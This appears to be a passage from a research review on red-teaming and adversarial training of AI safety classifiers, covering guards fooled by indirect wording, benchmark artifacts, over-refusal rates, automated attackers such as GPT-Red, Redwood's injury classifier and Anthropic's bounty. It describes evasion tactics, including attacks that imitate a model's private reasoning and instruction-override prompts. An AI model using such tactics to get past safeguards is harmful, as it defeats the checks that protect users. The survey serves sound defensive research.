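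Karne tested four guards, which are language models trained or instructed to label text as safe or unsafe. With thresholds set so that each guard flagged 1% of ordinary users' prompts, the guards flagged 76% to 99% of the requests when they were worded bluntly, but only 15% to 59% of the same requests when they were worded indirectly. Probes on the assistant's internal activity showed the same pattern. The assistant was also more likely to answer the indirect versions, so those were the requests that most needed a guard to catch them.

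When Karne graded the assistant's answers to indirect requests against the original requests, most of them were harmful. This suggests that an indirect request isn't necessarily a milder one.

Karne also altered the internal activity of one guard, Qwen3Guard, without changing the text. Shifting this activity by the average difference between indirect requests and blunter ones raised the guard's flagging rate from 26% to 100% on indirect requests that the assistant would answer. A shift calculated only from harmless requests had nearly the same effect, which is strong evidence that the guard treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm.

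Unlike Fomin's remedies, retraining on matched wordings helped a lot. After training on all three versions of each harmful request, Qwen3Guard caught 98% of the held-out requests that the assistant would answer, up from 24%. Training on the same data without the extra versions raised the figure only to 42%. The retrained guard also flagged more harmless prompts with indirect phrasing, until Karne added harmless requests written at the same levels of bluntness. The final version caught 89% and did better on outside benchmarks.

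As an alternative, Karne added harmless prompts that sound harmful, taken from an existing collection. The guard lost all its gains on outside benchmarks because it learned to discount indirect phrasing. The collection supplied only harmless prompts, so this looks like another case of a label tied to a source. Matching the wording of attacks and harmless prompts works for the same reason as having each writer produce both.

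### Who wrote the alarming words?

Trigger words are common in safety-testing datasets. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) counted the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely used. Phrases such as "without getting caught", "step-by-step instructions" and "commit identity theft" recur, although someone with bad intentions would seldom be so open about them. Golchin and Wetter also report that models which refused nearly all of the original requests complied with most of them once the openly alarming language was removed.

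They then measured repetition by comparing every pair of prompts within each dataset. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts are near-identical to at least one other, and 11% have a match at 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench is unique, compared with 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench is far less repetitive. At the same threshold, 16% of its prompts have a near-duplicate, compared with 3.5% of a matching sample of mathematics problems.

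A language model wrote most of AdvBench, so the repetition in the dataset reflects that model and its instructions more than the habits of people who write attacks. According to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced the dataset, the researchers wrote 50 harmful requests by hand. They showed five of these at a time to Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, a model without the usual safety training, and asked for ten more. The researchers' own tastes may still have had some influence, since the model was imitating their examples.

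HarmBench is closer to human writing than AdvBench is. Several of its creators designed the requests by hand, guided by GPT-4's summary of four AI companies' usage policies (*HarmBench*, 2024). But they modelled 200 of the 400 text requests on earlier datasets, including AdvBench, so some of AdvBench's phrasing may have carried over. Neither dataset came from a crowd of paid red-teamers.

Testing a classifier on a dataset left out of its training can make it look better at handling new material than it is, if a closely related dataset stays in the training data. Fomin tested this with AdvBench and HarmBench, which are linked. When he left out one at a time, his probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench, or 71% across the two. When he left out both, it caught 45% across the two.

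### Harmless requests that sound harmful

A classifier that reacts to trigger words will also flag innocent requests. Refusing or flagging a harmless request is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Training a model to refuse harmful requests more often tends to make it refuse harmless ones more often too.

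Researchers have two standard tests for whether models respond to intent or to wording. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), XSTest consists of 250 handwritten safe prompts, and its creators blamed false refusals mainly on models reacting to particular words. OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. The 2026 paper also found that small models refused more often when a prompt mentioned legal authority. A stated legitimate purpose should make a request look safer, so these extra refusals also suggest that models react to the vocabulary of a sensitive subject.

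Figurative language causes similar mistakes. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) includes a request for synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Gemma-3-12B refused it. Llama-3-8B answered, but a monitor reading its internal activity gave a false alarm. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a small safety classifier that gave false alarms on phrases such as "burn it down". It also flagged anything that began with an instruction to ignore previous instructions, even if the rest was harmless. But a substantial share of the classifier's apparent errors came from doubtful labels, so false-alarm rates on such tests partly reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful.

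The same system can make both kinds of error. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested models trained to resist attacks while acting as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The models wrongly rejected 25% to 71% of harmless content and missed 73% to 86% of attacks that avoided the usual cues. Moving the threshold alone would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

Recent assistants from large developers refuse much less. In June 2026, Anthropic reported how often its models refused requests on sensitive subjects that the company considered appropriate to answer. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the rates ranged from 0.01% for Claude Fable 5 to 0.59% for Claude Sonnet 5. With the system prompt used on the company's own chat site, they were 0.49% and 1.54%.

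These figures show that a model can discuss alarming subjects without refusing, but they don't include any false alarms from safety classifiers, because Anthropic tested the models without the separate safeguards it uses in its products. The requests were also about sensitive subjects, and may not have contained many misleading words. Sonnet 5 was slightly worse than its predecessor, mostly on questions about explosives, where it was sometimes overcautious about safety procedures and regulations.

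### Would a general model do better?

If specialised classifiers learn shortcuts from their training data, a developer could instead ask a general language model whether a prompt is harmful. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared the two approaches. GPT-4 caught 87% of direct harmful requests and about the same share of requests disguised by various attack methods, with 1.5% false alarms. A commercial detector, Lakera Guard, caught 67% and 78%, with 10% false alarms. (The column headings in their summary table appear to be swapped, so these rates follow their breakdown by type of harm.)

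Of two other detectors, LLM Guard caught 80% of the disguised requests but 0.2% of the direct ones, and Prompt Guard caught 55% and 5%. Both responded to the disguise rather than the harm. This is partly by design, since their makers offer them to detect attempts to hijack a model's instructions. A developer who relied on either to detect harmful intent would be poorly protected.

The comparison between GPT-4 and specialised systems has limitations. NVIDIA's NeMo, the specialised system that came closest to GPT-4 at catching attacks, itself works by sending GPT-3.5 an elaborate prompt. GPT-4 also helped to classify the test prompts before people reviewed them, which may have favoured it. All the models in the comparison are now old.

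Wang and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from a simpler test. Instead of training probes on the models, they asked the models directly whether each prompt was harmful, and nearly every answer was correct. They took this as evidence that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use that understanding. But they tested only ordinary attacks and harmless instructions, which a classifier that just counts words could also separate. They did not report how the models judged the harmless sentences that had fooled the probes.

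The same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, did much worse in other studies, where it judged harder material. One of these, *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), combines examples from seven benchmarks, including harmless prompts from XSTest.

| Study | Harmful material caught | Harmless material wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 99.8% of AdvBench, 99.5% of HarmBench | 0% of Alpaca and Dolly |
| Fomin | 86% of AdvBench and HarmBench combined, 7% of hidden instructions | 4% of five harmless datasets |
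| Hu | 92% of a mix from seven benchmarks | 85% of the same mix |

The studies also phrased the question differently, and phrasing can greatly change the results. When Fomin tried four phrasings on prompts with hidden instructions, the share that Llama caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false alarm rate ranged from 0.5% to 19%. Llama caught the most when asked to act as a security analyst, but with that phrasing it also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

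Hu tested six general models and four dedicated guards on identical examples. The guards raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more of the harmful content outside the categories they were designed to detect. The general models varied widely. OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones, while GPT-5.4-mini, a newer commercial model, also flagged 10% but missed 19%. Stronger general models seem to make a better trade-off between false alarms and misses, but a general model is not necessarily better than a guard.

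Fomin's comparison suggests that the type of attack also matters. At the same 3% false-alarm rate, the guard model Llama Guard caught 97% of directly harmful requests and his probe caught 64%. For instructions hidden in emails and documents, Llama Guard caught 27% and the probe caught 60%.

General models may still depend on wording. Of the four guards Karne tested, gpt-oss-safeguard, a large model that reasons about a written policy, was the least affected by bluntness. It still flagged 76% of the blunt requests but only 59% of the indirect ones, though this gap was much smaller than for the other guards.

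### What gives a dataset away

None of these experiments changed only the writers. Wang et al. and Karne used language models to reword the prompts, so they measured the effect of wording regardless of where it came from. When Fomin left out a dataset, he removed its writers along with its topics, format and any processing by its compilers.

Mosscap shows how much of what makes a dataset recognisable can come from something other than the attackers. Fomin placed the same instruction before every Mosscap prompt, which told the assistant to protect the password "LIGHTHOUSE". A classifier could recognise the dataset from that instruction alone. The email contest's prompts all have a subject line and a body, and nearly all have the same goal. The contest had 839 contestants, so one person's favorite phrase is unlikely to explain why its prompts are so easy to recognise.

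These two datasets account for nine of the 14 shortcuts that Fomin found on Llama. Format may not have caused all nine, since people who try to extract passwords may also share tricks and phrasing. The 20-point drop on Mosscap could come from its fixed instruction, its subject or its writers, and leaving out the whole dataset can't separate these causes.

There is much stronger evidence that safety classifiers use shortcuts than that they learn the habits of individual writers. A developer who sees a classifier fail on a new dataset has good reason to distrust its original score, but can't tell from the failure whether to hire different writers, change their instructions or find better harmless examples.

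## Do more rounds of attack teach more than the attacks themselves?

Repeated rounds of attack could help a model because writers are trying to fool it, because the developer updates it between rounds, or for both reasons. To measure the value of attacking, an experimenter has to compare the attacks with ordinary data, which people write without a model to fool. Measuring the value of updating also requires attacks on a model that never changes.

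Models become harder to fool over successive rounds of attack. In the hate-speech project of Vidgen and colleagues, 54.7% of entries fooled the classifier in the first round and 27.7% in the fourth. Kiela and colleagues note that in later rounds of Adversarial NLI, fewer than one attempt in ten produced an error that other people confirmed. But a model could become this much harder to fool just by learning its attackers' tricks. Three experiments used fixed tests to compare models trained on adversarial data with models trained on ordinary data, and their results seem to conflict.

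### Three rounds of offensive messages

Dinan and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments, in 2019. They began with a classifier trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. In each round, crowdworkers wrote 1,000 offensive messages that the classifier marked as safe, and the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. For comparison, workers also wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier.

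| Share of offensive messages containing | Ordinary data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 18.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| The word "not" | 2.8% | 5.8% | 5.5% | 9.8% |

Almost all of the fall in profanity came in the first round, before any classifier had trained on an attack, so it came from attacking a model rather than from updating it. The Wikipedia classifier already caught swearing, and workers stopped using it at once. The word "not" is better evidence for the effect of updating, because its share rose again in the third round.

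The table below gives the classifiers' F1 scores for offensive messages.

| Test | Wikipedia comments only | With 3,000 ordinary messages | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Round 1 attacks | 0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Round 2 attacks | 0 | 31.8 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
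| Round 3 attacks | 0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |

Each attack had to get past both the Wikipedia classifier and the latest one, so those two classifiers score zero on that round's attacks regardless of how good the classifiers are. On round 3 attacks, the second-round classifier scored zero and its predecessor scored 32.1, but the workers weren't trying to get past the predecessor, so the gap doesn't mean the second-round classifier was worse.

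On the round 3 attacks, the final classifier scored 59.9 and the one trained on ordinary messages scored 13.7, but the final classifier had trained on 800 other attacks from the same round. A fairer comparison uses classifiers trained on nothing from rounds 2 and 3. The one trained on a single round of attacks scored 32.1 on the round 3 attacks, and one trained on the same number of ordinary messages scored 12.3. If anything, this gap understates the benefit of training on attacks, since every round 3 attack had fooled a later classifier that had also trained on the first round's attacks.

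The first round of attacks taught the classifier something that ordinary messages did not, and that training still helped two rounds later. Some of the benefit may have come from learning the workers' habits, because Dinan and colleagues apparently didn't prevent the same people from writing both training and test messages. They also didn't have workers attack a fixed classifier for three rounds, so their results can't show what updating the classifier between rounds added.

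The final classifier caught slightly more of the offensive Wikipedia comments than the original (86% against 82%). But 29% of the comments it flagged were harmless, compared with 15% for the original, so it raised about two and a half times as many false alarms. An increase is to be expected, because workers earned points only for offensive messages that the classifier missed. Part of the increase may also come from the threshold for flagging a message, which Dinan and colleagues set to do well on the attacks.

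The gains also depended on the format of the attack. By the third round, workers were scoring only 1.6 points out of 5, down from 4.56 in the first. When Dinan and colleagues then showed them part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply, the average score rose to 2.89. Three rounds of single-message attacks hadn't prepared the classifier for replies that are offensive only in context, such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" in answer to "Should I hurt myself?"

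### What later rounds contain

More rounds can teach a model more only if the later ones contain something new. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) examined this for Adversarial NLI, the three-round inference project of Nie and colleagues. For each of 3,200 examples that had fooled the model, an expert recorded the kind or kinds of reasoning a reader would need, which took several hundred hours in total.

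| Reasoning needed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, including dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic logic and word meaning, including negation | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Working out who or what a phrase refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Unusual syntax, implied meanings and wordplay | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Outside knowledge and plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

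The drop in numerical reasoning seems to come mostly from the third round's new kinds of source text, not from the writers giving up on numbers. Only 3.5% of the examples based on fiction, 10.5% of those based on step-by-step instructions and 17.2% of those based on news needed numerical reasoning. For examples based on Wikipedia, the figure was 39.7%, almost exactly the average of the first two rounds.

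The rise in basic logic between the first two rounds is harder to attribute to a change in source text, since both rounds used Wikipedia. Williams and colleagues also found that negation became much more common between the first round and the third. Dinan and colleagues' workers had also turned to the word "not" on a different task, so negation was probably a common weakness of models at the time and not just a habit of one group of workers.

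The hate-speech project is a more direct check, because Vidgen and colleagues trained classifiers on each round separately. Each score below is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless text. About half of each test came from annotators who had written none of the training data.

| Training data | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 only | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
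| Round 2 only | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |
| Round 3 only | 78.6 | 74.1 | 73.2 |
| Round 4 only | 76.8 | 77.2 | 69.6 |
| Rounds 1 to 3 plus 11 older datasets | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

A classifier trained only on data from the second round did nearly as well as one trained on the first three rounds and the older datasets together. On the fourth round's test, training on fourth-round data gave worse results than training on second-round data. A change in the instructions apparently mattered most. In the second round, Vidgen and colleagues introduced the small edits that reverse a text's label and gave annotators a list of known weaknesses in hate-speech detectors. The tests for rounds 2 to 4 also contain such edits, which partly explains why a classifier trained on first-round data did so badly on them.

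Vidgen and colleagues also used HateCheck, an outside test with 29 categories of hateful and harmless statements. Accuracy rose from 60% for the classifier that annotators attacked in the first round to 95% for the one they attacked in the fourth. After training on the first round, the classifier correctly labeled 91% of the hateful statements but only 67% of the harmless ones. By the last round, those figures were 95% and 93%. The label-reversing edits presumably helped. However, Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that the list of weaknesses given to annotators overlapped with much of HateCheck, so the test was not fully independent.

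### One round with writers assigned at random

None of these projects can rule out that people who attack models are different from people who write ordinary examples. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, addressed this by randomly assigning workers to try to fool BERT, try to fool ELECTRA or write questions with no model. All 741 writers drew on the same pool of Wikipedia passages and received a base pay of 75 cents for five questions. The attackers also earned 15 cents for each question the model got wrong.

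Kaushik and colleagues made three training sets of about 11,300 questions each for the part of the study in which workers attacked BERT. For example, if two of the five questions a worker wrote about a passage had fooled BERT, the first set included those two, the second included two chosen at random from the same five, and the third included two ordinary questions about that passage. The sets therefore covered the same passages in the same proportions.

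They tested models on the three adversarial datasets of Bartolo and colleagues and on 12 other question-answering datasets, whose subjects range from biology to film plots. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over the datasets in each group.

| Training questions | RoBERTa, adversarial tests | RoBERTa, 12 outside datasets | BERT, adversarial tests | BERT, 12 outside datasets |
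|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks only | 32.8 | 38.0 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Random sample of all attempts | 33.5 | 42.6 | 19.5 | 30.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 24.3 | 43.9 | 17.7 | 33.2 |

RoBERTa did about nine points better on the adversarial tests after training on either kind of adversarial data. For BERT, the advantage was small or absent. On the outside datasets, both models had their highest average after training on ordinary questions, and for BERT the lead was statistically significant on 9 of the 12. One of the exceptions was DROP, an adversarial dataset that requires a lot of arithmetic. RoBERTa scored between 34% and 38% on it after training on the attacks on BERT, compared with 24% after training on ordinary questions.

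#### Does the attempt matter more than the success?

In all four columns, the successful attacks did worse on average than the random sample, which includes many failures. This is evidence against the idea that a model learns the most from questions that fooled another model. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the process of trying to fool a model explains their results more than success does. Workers who are trying to fool a model write differently even when they fail, so the failed attempts seem to be worth keeping.

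There are other possible explanations. Checkers reviewed only about a fifth of the questions, so the successful attacks probably include more wrongly marked answers than the random sample. Keeping only the successes also leaves out the kinds of question the model could already handle. The table shows how often different question words appeared in the validation questions.

| First word | Successful attacks | Random sample of attempts | Ordinary questions |
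|---|---|---|---|
| What | 52% | 44% | 37% |
| Who | 14% | 16% | 19% |
| When | 4% | 9% | 13% |

BERT was probably good at finding dates. Workers who noticed this asked fewer "when" questions, which lowered the share of such questions from 13% to 9%. Discarding the questions that failed to fool BERT lowered it further, to 4%. So the range of questions narrowed partly because of what people wrote and partly because of what the researchers kept. A developer can avoid the second effect by training on failed attacks as well.

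Adding ordinary data also helps. When Kaushik and colleagues added 23,100 ordinary questions to each set, BERT's average deficit on the outside datasets fell from 9.8 points to 6.1 for the successful attacks and from 3.0 to 1.8 for the random sample.

### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Wallace and colleagues suspected one round was too few. They ran 20 rounds of an inference task on only ten paragraphs of source text, so that a model could improve quickly. Workers wrote sentences, and a model decided whether each one followed from the paragraph. One group wrote with no model, another attacked a model that never changed, and a third attacked a model updated after every round. Nobody could join more than one group. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences, of which about 7,000 passed checks by other workers.

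The test consisted of about 1,000 sentences on the same paragraphs, written without a model to fool. Three of the researchers wrote roughly two-thirds of them, and five outside experts on inference wrote the rest. Nobody from the crowd contributed, so this was a test on new writers.

The ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. Models trained on it then stopped improving, while the others kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against the updated target made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the other model. People averaged 93.2%.

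This experiment included a fixed target, so it can separate the effect of updating the target from the effect of attacking it. After 20 rounds, training on attacks against the fixed model gave significantly better results than training on ordinary data, and training on attacks against the updated model gave significantly better results than either. Wallace and colleagues also trained a newer model, ALBERT, on all three sets. It scored 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with attacks on the fixed model and 85.8% with attacks on the updated one. For ALBERT, attacking therefore added about 1.5 points, and updating the target added another 1.2.

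Each adversarial sentence cost about twice as much as an ordinary one because people took longer to write and check it. Wallace and colleagues still consider adversarial sentences better value, since more ordinary sentences would have added little by the end.

#### Were the attacks more varied?

Wallace and colleagues compared equal numbers of sentences from the three groups.

| Measure | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
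|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different pairs of neighbouring words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Average similarity to the closest other sentence | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |

The larger vocabulary is weak evidence of variety, because the sentences written against the updated model were about 20% longer than the ordinary ones and would contain more distinct words anyway. Similarity between sentences is better evidence. Sentences written against the fixed model resembled each other slightly more than ordinary sentences did, and those written against the updated model resembled each other less. Defenders of repeated attack predict this pattern, but the differences are small and don't show whether individual writers became less repetitive.

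The sentences also became more grammatically complex over the rounds when the model was updated, but not in the other two groups.

The evidence on artifacts is mixed. Wallace and colleagues trained a model to answer from the sentence alone, without the paragraph. It was right 75.4% of the time on ordinary data, 69.3% on attacks against the fixed model and 69.7% on attacks against the updated one. They take this as a sign that adversarial data contains fewer artifacts. But the ordinary data was also less balanced. Always answering "doesn't follow" would have scored about 58.5%, 56.3% and 54.6% respectively. The model beat that baseline by 16.9 points on the ordinary data and 15.1 on the attacks against the updated model, so the difference in balance accounts for most of the gap between those two datasets.

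Attacks on the updated model also produced data with less of another known artifact. A sentence that shares nearly all its words with the paragraph is more likely to follow from it, so a model can learn to count shared words instead of using their meaning. In the ordinary data, 54.2% of such sentences followed from the paragraph, compared with 41.5% of all sentences. In the attacks on the updated model, the figures were 47.3% and 45.4%, so counting shared words would help a model very little.

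Twenty rounds made the model better at judging sentences about ten paragraphs, but the adversarial data brought no advantage on two outside datasets. These were HANS, which tests whether models rely on shared words, and a part of MultiNLI with unfamiliar kinds of text. The model's accuracy on these tests was about the same with all three sets of training data, and about the same as before it had trained on any of the new sentences.

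### Why the results differ

The number of rounds can't fully explain the difference between the last two experiments, because data from attacks on the fixed model eventually did better than ordinary data too. Kaushik and colleagues also collected their data from attacks on fixed models, so the lack of updates can't by itself explain why their data did worse than ordinary data on most outside datasets.

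The experiments also differ in how much the writers produced about each text. Wallace and colleagues' workers had written about 220 sentences per paragraph by the end of the fourth round, when ordinary data was still ahead. Kaushik and colleagues' BERT training sets contain about three questions per passage. The first few questions about a passage are probably different enough to be useful without a model to fool. After a few hundred, ordinary writers start repeating each other, and a model that filters out obvious ideas becomes more valuable. This would explain why ordinary data led at first and then levelled off, but neither experiment tested it by varying the number of texts.

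The experiments also use "outside" to mean different things.

| Test | New writers? | New texts or tasks? | Which training data did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues, round 3 attacks | Same pool | Same task | Adversarial |
| Wallace and colleagues, expert sentences | Yes | Same paragraphs | Adversarial, after four rounds |
| Kaushik and colleagues, adversarial tests | Different project | New passages, same kind of task | Adversarial for RoBERTa, mixed for BERT |
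| Kaushik and colleagues, 12 outside datasets | Yes | New texts and sometimes new kinds of question | Mostly ordinary |
| Wallace and colleagues, HANS and MultiNLI | Yes | New texts, same kind of task | Neither |

Models trained on adversarial data tended to do better with new writers when the task stayed close to the one in training, but they lost that advantage when the material changed too. Seen this way, the results conflict much less. The expert test is the strongest evidence here that models learn more than their writers' habits, because the experts had no part in writing the training data. The losses on outside datasets also occurred with new writers, but the new texts and questions could explain them without any role for personal style.

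The lack of a lasting advantage also fits the theory of Shirali and colleagues, who proved that in the worst case, rounds beyond the third add little. Their proof doesn't rule out the steady gains that Wallace and colleagues saw, though those gains were levelling off by round 20, well short of human accuracy.

In safety training, the value of more rounds may depend on how broad a danger the developer wants to guard against. A classifier for requests about nerve agents covers a subject small enough for red-teamers to attack hundreds of times, much like one of Wallace and colleagues' paragraphs. A general assistant is closer to the question-answering case, with far more subjects than its red-teamers can cover in depth. On this evidence, many rounds would help the narrow classifier more. A developer of a general assistant would do better to start with a broad mix of ordinary and adversarial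 prompts and save repeated attacks for the subjects where mistakes are most dangerous.

### Rounds of attack on current models

The closest modern equivalent uses machines in place of the human writers. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained one language model to attack others. Eric Wallace had also led the 20-round experiment, while at Berkeley. One controlled test compared three attackers that tried to make a small GPT-5 model break a rule set by its developer, such as never revealing a PIN. The first was a fixed model with a prompt, the second was a fixed model that could test its attacks on the target before choosing one, and the third trained continually as the target improved.

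The target that faced the continually trained attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on tests kept out of its training. This shows the value of an attacker that learns over time. It doesn't repeat the earlier comparison between fixed and updated targets, because OpenAI was also training the target in all three cases. Early attacks claimed to override the developer's instructions, while some later ones imitated the target's private reasoning so that it would mistake the attacker's instructions for its own thoughts.

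Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also trained attackers against fixed targets. These attackers learned mainly to beat the target they trained on, did worse against others and were more likely to settle on a few strategies. This fits the earlier finding that people attacking a fixed model repeat themselves more, though OpenAI gives no figures. Even when a single target was updated, the attacker in early trials often settled on a narrow class of attacks until it had several different targets to beat. A developer who runs human red-teaming could copy the use of several targets by rotating writers among models.

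Two smaller projects suggest the same. In *Active Attacks* (2025), the target model received more safety training at regular intervals, and the attacking model's prompts became more varied with every round. In *RvB* (2026), one AI system attacked and another wrote filters to block it. The share of attacks blocked rose from 0% to 45%, and filters from later rounds still worked against earlier attacks. The final filters also did better than the first ones on four outside benchmarks. But *RvB* compared only early and late filters, so the improvement could come from exposure to more attacks, whether or not the attacker had to keep changing them.

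## Does the protection hold against attackers outside the pool?

Part of the protection holds against outside attackers, people who attack a model but wrote none of its training data. Anthropic's recent safety classifiers block nearly all of a large set of attacks that such people had already written. People who can keep trying usually still succeed, but that doesn't show that a model has learned its writers' habits.

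### Fixed attacks and live attackers

Researchers run two kinds of test with outsiders, and the results are easy to confuse. In a fixed test, they collect attacks from new people and run them all on the model. The share that succeeds shows how well the training carries over to those people's attacks. Wallace and colleagues ran this kind of test with expert-written sentences. Fomin ran one with datasets left out of training, though those datasets differed from the training data in more than who wrote them.

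In a live test, new people attack the model, see its answers and adjust their attacks until they succeed or run out of time. This measures worst-case strength, meaning how much effort it takes to find the model's weakest point.

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise harmful intent but still misses one attack in 200, whoever writes it. If a new person makes n independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is:

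1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 92% chance in 500, regardless of anyone's writing habits. Real attackers learn from each answer, so they may need fewer attempts. A classifier that had learned only its writers' phrases would also fail, probably much sooner. A researcher therefore couldn't tell the two classifiers apart from the failure alone, and would need to compare how long outsiders took with how long the people who wrote the training data took.

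A good result on a fixed test doesn't guarantee that a model will withstand the strongest attacks either, because the test's writers may have been targeting a different model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers who keep adapting typically defeat defences that used to work.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made an early attempt to use human attackers to make a model robust in the worst case. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model add one sentence to short excerpts of fan fiction. A classifier with 304 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, then had to block any sentence that introduced a new injury, including illness or death.

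Redwood hired people through Upwork and the data company Surge AI to write passages that described an injury but got a low score from the classifier. Surge AI reports that the best attackers had a background in creative writing, some understanding of AI and a lot of patience. The training set gained 1,492 examples written by hand, 12,514 machine paraphrases of such examples and 4,904 examples people wrote with software that suggested edits. Not all of these were real attacks, since raters found an injury in only 46% of the handwritten examples, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the software-assisted ones.

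Contractors then attacked versions of the classifier from before and after this training. The table gives the average time they needed per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Attackers' tools | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No editing software | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| Editing software | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

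The training roughly doubled the time attackers needed to find a failure. But the attackers apparently came from the same group of contractors who had supplied the training examples. A classifier that had merely learned the contractors' favourite tactics would also have taken them longer to beat.

Ziegler and colleagues found some protection against a new kind of attack, though not necessarily against new attackers. They tested one classifier trained on the handwritten examples and another trained on the paraphrases as well. Neither had seen an attack made with the editing software, yet contractors using the software took longer to beat each classifier than the one before it.

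On ordinary story continuations, the training made no measurable difference. Every version missed two or three of 2,447 injuries, which left little room for improvement. They missed so few because they blocked anything they rated more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury, which also meant blocking about a quarter of the harmless continuations.

In most of the contractors' successful attacks, the injury was only implied. Using the same software, one of Redwood's researchers took about an hour to find one in which a character unmistakably dies. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the failures people find depend greatly on who is looking. The researcher belonged to the project but not to the pool of hired writers, so this is a small piece of evidence that a different attacker can find worse failures. It is only one person's result, and nobody measured how long the same person would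 have needed before the model's adversarial training.

#### Redwood's second thoughts

Four months after the paper, Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), judged the work more harshly in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. Redwood had hoped for a classifier that never let an injury through and had fallen well short. He wrote that the tone of its original announcement had been too positive. A colleague had since taken about 40 minutes to find another plain description of a death, which the classifier rated as only 0.10% likely to contain an injury.

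Ziegler, who had led a project to collect adversarial data, also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising "telltale signs" of Redwood's own attacks, without becoming more robust to other attacks.

One follow-up result fits his suspicion. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, the classifier labelled as safe more than 99% of the software-assisted examples kept out of its training, although most of them described injuries. It had caught such examples only because Redwood's threshold was so low. Training had apparently raised the classifier's injury scores for these passages slightly without teaching it to recognise the injuries in them. Ziegler's explanation was that the model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 examples.

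Even if the classifier learned telltale signs, they may not have been the writers' personal habits. The editing software took its suggestions from a language model, so it could have left similar word choices in everyone's work. Redwood also asked contractors to get the classifier's score as low as possible while still describing an injury, which encouraged borderline cases.

The contractors also had personal or shared habits. According to Ziegler's post, many found simple tactics and used them repeatedly. Surge AI similarly reported that its team would "double down" on an approach that worked. Redwood updated the classifier only once while collecting the software-assisted examples. Ziegler thought that collecting many small batches, and retraining after each, would have forced contractors to try other tactics. Redwood didn't test this, and the project can't separate the writers' influence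 from that of the software and instructions.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed results from outside attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One checks the user's prompt and another checks the assistant's answer as it appears.

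Anthropic used a language model rather than a hired crowd to write the training attacks. The company drew up a list of rules, called a constitution, about what to allow and what to block, and the model wrote examples of both. Other programs varied the wording, translated the examples and generated attacks from descriptions of known methods. Anthropic added harmless material from other sources to reduce false alarms. It chose classifiers partly because training the assistant itself on successful red-team attacks had not generalised reliably in early experiments, for instance from ordinary text to computer code. Sharma and colleagues give no figures for this result.

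#### The first bounty

Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws. About 800 people applied, mostly in response to a public announcement. An AI model scored their applications for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated. Most of those invited had attacked language models before.

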